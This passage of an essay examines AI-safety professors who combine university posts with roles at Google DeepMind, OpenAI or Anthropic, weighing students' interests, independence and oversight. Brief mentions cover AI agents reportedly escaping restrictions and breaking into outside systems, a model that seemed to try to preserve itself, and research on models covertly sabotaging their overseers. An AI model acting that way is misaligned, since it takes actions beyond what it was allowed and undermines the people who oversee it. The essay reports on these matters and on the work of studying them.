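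Google also decides which division its safety staff work in. DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 that moving the responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs would bring it closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

That report concerns the responsibility team and is not evidence that Google moved Dragan's teams or changed whom they report to. It matters to her indirectly because the responsibility staff she expected to work closely with may now have different priorities. The reorganisation also shows that a university post offers little protection against such changes. Dragan could return to Berkeley if she objected, but her post there gives her no say in where Google puts a safety team, and most people on such a team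 have no university post to return to.

### Time and attention

Dragan's duties at Google DeepMind seem too broad for anyone to carry out in half a week. A professor who tried would regularly have to choose between a model launch and a student's thesis, and the launch would usually have the earlier deadline.

Full leave solves this problem for the company, since the professor has no lectures or committee work, but makes it worse for the university. A professor who spends 80% of the week at a company still owes the university one day a week, and one who splits the week evenly owes two and a half. A professor on full leave owes no regular hours, so students depend on whatever time the professor chooses to give them.

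It is difficult to tell how this works out in Dragan's lab, because she has not published how many hours she spends on it. Any time she gives it has to come from her work at Google or from her evenings and weekends, and if she gives it very little, her students get little advice from their well-known adviser. The Minecraft paper shows that she was still putting her name to Berkeley research in 2025, although some of the work may date from before her leave.

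Many universities also limit extended leave to two or three years, according to Patel and colleagues, but company projects such as building a new lab often need longer. Some departments have responded by moving professors into posts without tenure or permanently reducing their appointments to part-time. Patel and colleagues recommend that anyone on extended leave give the university a timetable, along with plans for teaching, mentoring, service and conflicts of interest. Dragan's leave has probably lasted more than two years. The University of California allows yearly renewals, which give the professor flexibility but make it hard for the department to plan.

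One argument for leave is that it makes clear where the professor's time is going. With a split appointment, each employer may expect more than its share, and a department may count on a professor who is rarely there. When a professor is formally on leave, the department knows it needs someone else to teach the course. This argument gets weaker with each renewal, because temporary cover suits an absence of one or two years better than one with no clear end.

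How much the lost teaching matters depends partly on how soon very capable AI arrives. Dragan's colleagues at Google DeepMind thought it could plausibly arrive by 2030. A doctoral student who starts in 2026 and takes five years will finish in 2031. If the 2030 date is right, an hour Dragan spends on Gemini may do more for safety than an hour training that student. But she would also have less reason to keep the Berkeley post, because she might return to it only after the most important decisions have been made.

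If powerful AI takes longer to arrive, the field will need the researchers whom professors like Dragan would have trained. Ed Lazowska, a professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that companies' recruitment of top faculty is a tragedy of the commons. Each company gains from the professors it hires, but together the companies reduce the supply of new experts they all need. Google DeepMind's safety teams also draw on that supply.

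## How other professors' arrangements compare

Defenders and critics of dual affiliation disagree on three points:

- whether a professor's university work and company work improve each other
- whether students still get the teaching and advice they need
- whether the professor stays free to speak publicly and to leave the company

Six other professors have worked for an AI company, or overseen one, without giving up a university post.

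| Professor | Posts | Form and dates | Teaching and students | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boaz Barak | Harvard; technical staff at OpenAI | Both at once; time split not public | Teaches a course on AI safety | Holds both |
| Samuel Bowman | New York University (NYU); leads a research group at Anthropic | Leave since 2022 | Stopped taking new students | Still on leave |
| David Duvenaud | Toronto; led a team at Anthropic | Extended sabbatical, June 2023 to October 2024 | No public details for the sabbatical | Back at Toronto |
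| Scott Aaronson | University of Texas at Austin; contractor at OpenAI | Leave, 2022 to 2024 | Kept advising, dropped a course | Back at Austin |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon; chairs OpenAI's safety committee | Board seat since August 2024 | Heads his department | Holds both |
| Doina Precup | McGill; heads Google DeepMind's Montreal office | Both at once since 2017 | Teaches at McGill | No known change |

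These cases can't show how dual affiliation usually turns out, because there are only six, involving three companies, and they exclude anyone who refused an arrangement. A reader commenting on Aaronson's May 2024 blog post *Openness on OpenAI* had turned down a consulting agreement because it would have barred criticism of the company. Most of the evidence also comes from the professors' own web pages and blogs, where people rarely complain about a current employer. Only Kolter's role has attracted much outside reporting.

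### Whether the work carries over

Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who had mostly worked on quantum computing. In June 2022, he announced in *OpenAI!* that he would spend a year on the theory of AI safety. He wanted to find out what computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers, could contribute, and admitted that he didn't yet know.

One of Aaronson's ideas was to study how a weaker agent could check a stronger one. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, for example, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two. If something similar holds for AI, people could verify work they could not have done themselves. Aaronson noted that the gap in difficulty between producing and checking is smaller in machine learning than theorists expect it to be for the hardest puzzles, so it was unclear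 how much this would help.

Aaronson's year at OpenAI became two, and he continued to work on AI alignment after returning to Austin. In 2025, he announced in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* a grant for a group of students and postdocs to work on some of the topics he had studied at OpenAI, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on such problems. The grant was worth $1.65 million over three years, according to Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. His time at OpenAI therefore changed what a university group studies, and the new group did not depend on OpenAI's money.

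Aaronson had less success in changing the product. His post at OpenAI let him develop a watermarking method, which hides a statistical pattern in a chatbot's text so that a detection tool can identify the source, but other people decided whether to use it. He later wrote that OpenAI never deployed the method, partly because it feared losing customers, and that Google DeepMind had deployed something very similar.

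Duvenaud's research also changed direction. According to his CV, he led a team of five at Anthropic that built evaluations to meet commitments in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on severe risks. He also co-authored *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models*, a 2024 paper on testing whether a model could covertly undermine the people overseeing it.

Back in Toronto, Duvenaud turned to gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he imagined people whose only income came from the state. They might have no way to get ahead except by campaigning for their own group to receive more. This could happen even if every company's models did what their users wanted, so a company has less reason to assign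 a team to this problem than to tests for sabotage. Duvenaud's case suggests that the shift towards company topics that Yue found can end when the job does.

Neither professor can show that he needed two posts to spread his ideas. Paul Christiano, whom Aaronson taught as an undergraduate at MIT, had brought ideas from complexity theory into AI safety years before Aaronson took up the subject. Aaronson wrote that he was following in his student's footsteps. The ideas reached OpenAI because Aaronson had taught Christiano, who later worked there.

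### What students get

Barak describes himself in his biography as a Harvard professor of computer science and a member of OpenAI's technical staff who works on alignment and safety. He still teaches the subject, and his course page, *CS 2881R* (2025), lists a graduate class on AI safety that met for nearly three hours every Thursday in autumn 2025, with four teaching fellows.

The course ran again in 2026. Lecture notes that Barak (2026) posted in October list talks by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. Some of the students who wrote the notes were undergraduates, and one was a second-year student already doing safety research. So Barak's arrangement serves the classroom students who, according to Gofman and Jin's findings, have the most to lose. It is harder to tell how much time his doctoral students get, because his biography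 does not explain how he divides his week.

Precup has combined her posts for longer than the other five. She joined McGill in 2000 and has led DeepMind's Montreal office since 2017, while continuing to teach and serving as an associate dean of research. Having the office and the university in the same city probably helps. Her example shows that a split can last for years, though her research is mainly on reinforcement learning, not safety. How long she has held both posts also doesn't show what her students think of the arrangement.

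Aaronson called his arrangement a leave, but he planned to spend 30% of his time running his quantum computing centre at Austin and working with his students and postdocs. That is a day and a half of a five-day week, compared with the one day that LeCun's 80% at Facebook would have left for his university. Aaronson also worked mostly from home in Texas. Professors who are "on leave" can therefore commit very different amounts of time to their students, which is one reason we can't infer much about Dragan's lab from the word alone.

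Aaronson did drop his course on quantum information. When a student who had hoped to take it asked about this, he replied that such students had given him "more pause than anything else" and suggested waiting until 2023–24. But according to his home page, he was on leave that year too. Unless someone else taught the course, a student who took his advice waited a year for nothing. Aaronson gave the advice in good faith, since he expected to be back. Such mistakes are easy to make when leave is extended a year at a time, as it is at the University of California.

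Bowman's arrangement is the closest to Dragan's, because he too took leave to lead safety research at a company. On a 2024 version of his NYU page, Bowman described an extended research leave from 2022 "through at least 2025". He was still advising research at NYU but not accepting new students. The university's page, *Sam Bowman*, lists him as on leave through at least spring 2025.

Bowman has since stopped giving an end date for his leave from NYU. In his Foresight Institute profile, which was online in September 2026, he calls it a "long-term leave" and refers to the time "when I was active at NYU". He led the university's Alignment Research Group until 2024.

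Bowman's decision to stop taking new students was fair to applicants, who could choose another adviser, and let him concentrate on the students he already had. A student who joined him in 2021 and took five years would have finished in 2026. But after four years of leave, he is still on NYU's faculty as an alignment researcher and no longer trains new doctoral students there. He now does some of his teaching outside the university, as a mentor for MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. MATS's page *Sam Bowman* lists control and red-teaming among his subjects.

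### Speaking and leaving

Aaronson was bound by OpenAI's secrecy rules even though he held a university post. He signed a non-disclosure agreement, and in a talk he posted in November 2022, he said he was not allowed to discuss some topics, such as the capabilities of the newest systems (Aaronson, 2022). He could still blog about AI safety in general, and he did.

By May 2024, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited Aaronson and then been his bosses, had both resigned, and OpenAI was splitting up the safety team they had led. Readers asked Aaronson that month whether he had agreed not to criticise the company. He said that, as far as he knew, he had not. One reader worried that departing staff who refused to sign such an agreement would forfeit their OpenAI shares. Aaronson replied that he was a temporary contractor and had no shares to lose.

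His contract may therefore have protected his freedom to speak as much as his professorship did. A tenured professor with a large shareholding would have a salary to return to but could still lose a lot by speaking out. Universities that approve leaves could ask about this.

Aaronson also wrote that he never wanted to have to "speak for an organization rather than myself". Dragan's job includes speaking for one, a difference that taking leave does not remove. Yet Aaronson was not especially critical of OpenAI either. He described the people he had met there as earnest and "dead serious" about their mission. His description may be accurate, since he knew them, but it is also what one would expect if working for a company shifts private judgment, as Moore and colleagues found with the advisers they studied.

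Barak also writes publicly about AI, but his posts are a weak test of his independence from OpenAI. His profile on a discussion forum, where he names both employers, lists a January 2026 essay on the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Commenting on a competitor's rules carries little risk for him at OpenAI. Another post from that month promotes work on OpenAI's alignment site.

Duvenaud has been prominent in public debate since his return, writing opinion pieces for *The Guardian* and *The Economist* in 2025. He has also become a scientific adviser to several organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. But he had spoken to the press about AI risk before he joined Anthropic, so his time there may not have changed how freely he speaks.

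None of the six professors is known to have left a company in protest, so they provide no example of the protection that a chair is supposed to give. Aaronson's leave was already due to end in the summer of 2024, and Duvenaud describes his departure as the end of a sabbatical. Researchers do resign over safety. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

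Bowman's case suggests that this protection also weakens with time. He can presumably still go back to NYU, but he would have to recruit new students. A professor who returns after a year still has a working lab, but one who returns after four or five may have little more than a salary and an office. A manager would then have less reason to fear the professor's resignation.

### Overseeing a company and being managed by it

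OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in August 2024 rather than hiring him to do research (OpenAI, 2024). He remained head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, as the university noted in *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. His main job is at the university, and no OpenAI executive assigns his work.

At first the committee could only make recommendations. In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it and Kolter became chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. A year later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight central to the agreements that let OpenAI restructure as a more conventional for-profit business.

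Under those agreements, Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the business. He may attend the business's board meetings as an observer and see information about its safety decisions. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most important roles* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a four-member panel with authority to halt releases. Kolter put it more mildly, saying the panel could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

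An overseer and a manager have different kinds of influence. Dragan's teams train Gemini to behave safely, so she can improve a model before anyone considers releasing it, but Google can reorganise her teams or overrule her. Kolter can't train a model and relies on OpenAI for information, but he can, at least on paper, stop a launch that its managers want. Aaronson had no such power when OpenAI decided against watermarking.

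The public does not know whether Kolter's committee has ever used its power to halt a release or require changes to one. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's role, especially if the committee could hire staff, but warned that the commitments might be "just the words on paper".

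Public evidence since then has not settled the question. In September 2026 the non-profit OpenAI Foundation confirmed that Kolter still chaired the committee. OpenAI was then facing criticism because its agents had escaped their restrictions and broken into outside computer systems. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Сизов wrote that the committee has the final say on new models but that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. So far, Aaronson has told the public more about OpenAI's watermarking decision than Kolter has about any safety decision there, although a newspaper had already reported on the watermarking.

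Confidentiality still leaves room for general criticism. Christiano, Aaronson's former student, joined the committee that month. On the day of the announcement, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. An employee who explains a company's safety rules would find it much harder to publish such a statement. But Christiano added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's specific practices, and he wrote the statement before he had served on the committee during a disputed launch.

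Overseers don't report to a manager at the company, but they can still have conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the business that Kolter's committee supervises. Kolter is also a co-founder of Gray Swan AI, which works on AI security, and a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. An AI security firm has a commercial interest in how developers protect their models, whether or not it does business with OpenAI. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' study were outsiders too, and they still leaned towards their supposed client.

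A board seat takes less away from the university than a company job does, because a board member can still run a department. But board members are too few to do a company's safety work. OpenAI needs a handful of people on Kolter's committee and many more to build the safeguards the committee reviews.

### Advising without a second post

Company researchers can also help university researchers without joining a faculty. Shah and Farquhar report that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which was part of Dragan's organisation in 2024, advised on over 70 pieces of outside work in two years. If the team is still about the size it was in 2024, that is roughly one piece per member each year.

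In one case, the team investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour. Team members then supervised outside researchers developing methods for this kind of inquiry, which they call model forensics. The team has also released tools that outsiders can use, without a Google contract, to study the inner workings of Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models.

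This achieves much of the first benefit that defenders want from dual affiliation, because people outside a company learn what matters inside it without leaving a department short of a teacher. It can also spread a company's priorities. Shah and Farquhar believe the team significantly influenced researchers elsewhere when it gave up most of its work on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts. Professors with no Google contract may have changed course as well.

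Students get less from outside advice than from a professor. An adviser at Google can suggest an experiment or spot a flaw in a draft, but has no duty to teach a course or see a thesis through. If a model launch keeps the adviser busy all spring, the student has no claim on that time. The team itself supplied the figure of 70, which combines work of very different sizes, so a few conversations about a paper may count the same as months of supervision. An adviser who falls out with Google over a launch also has no university post to return to.
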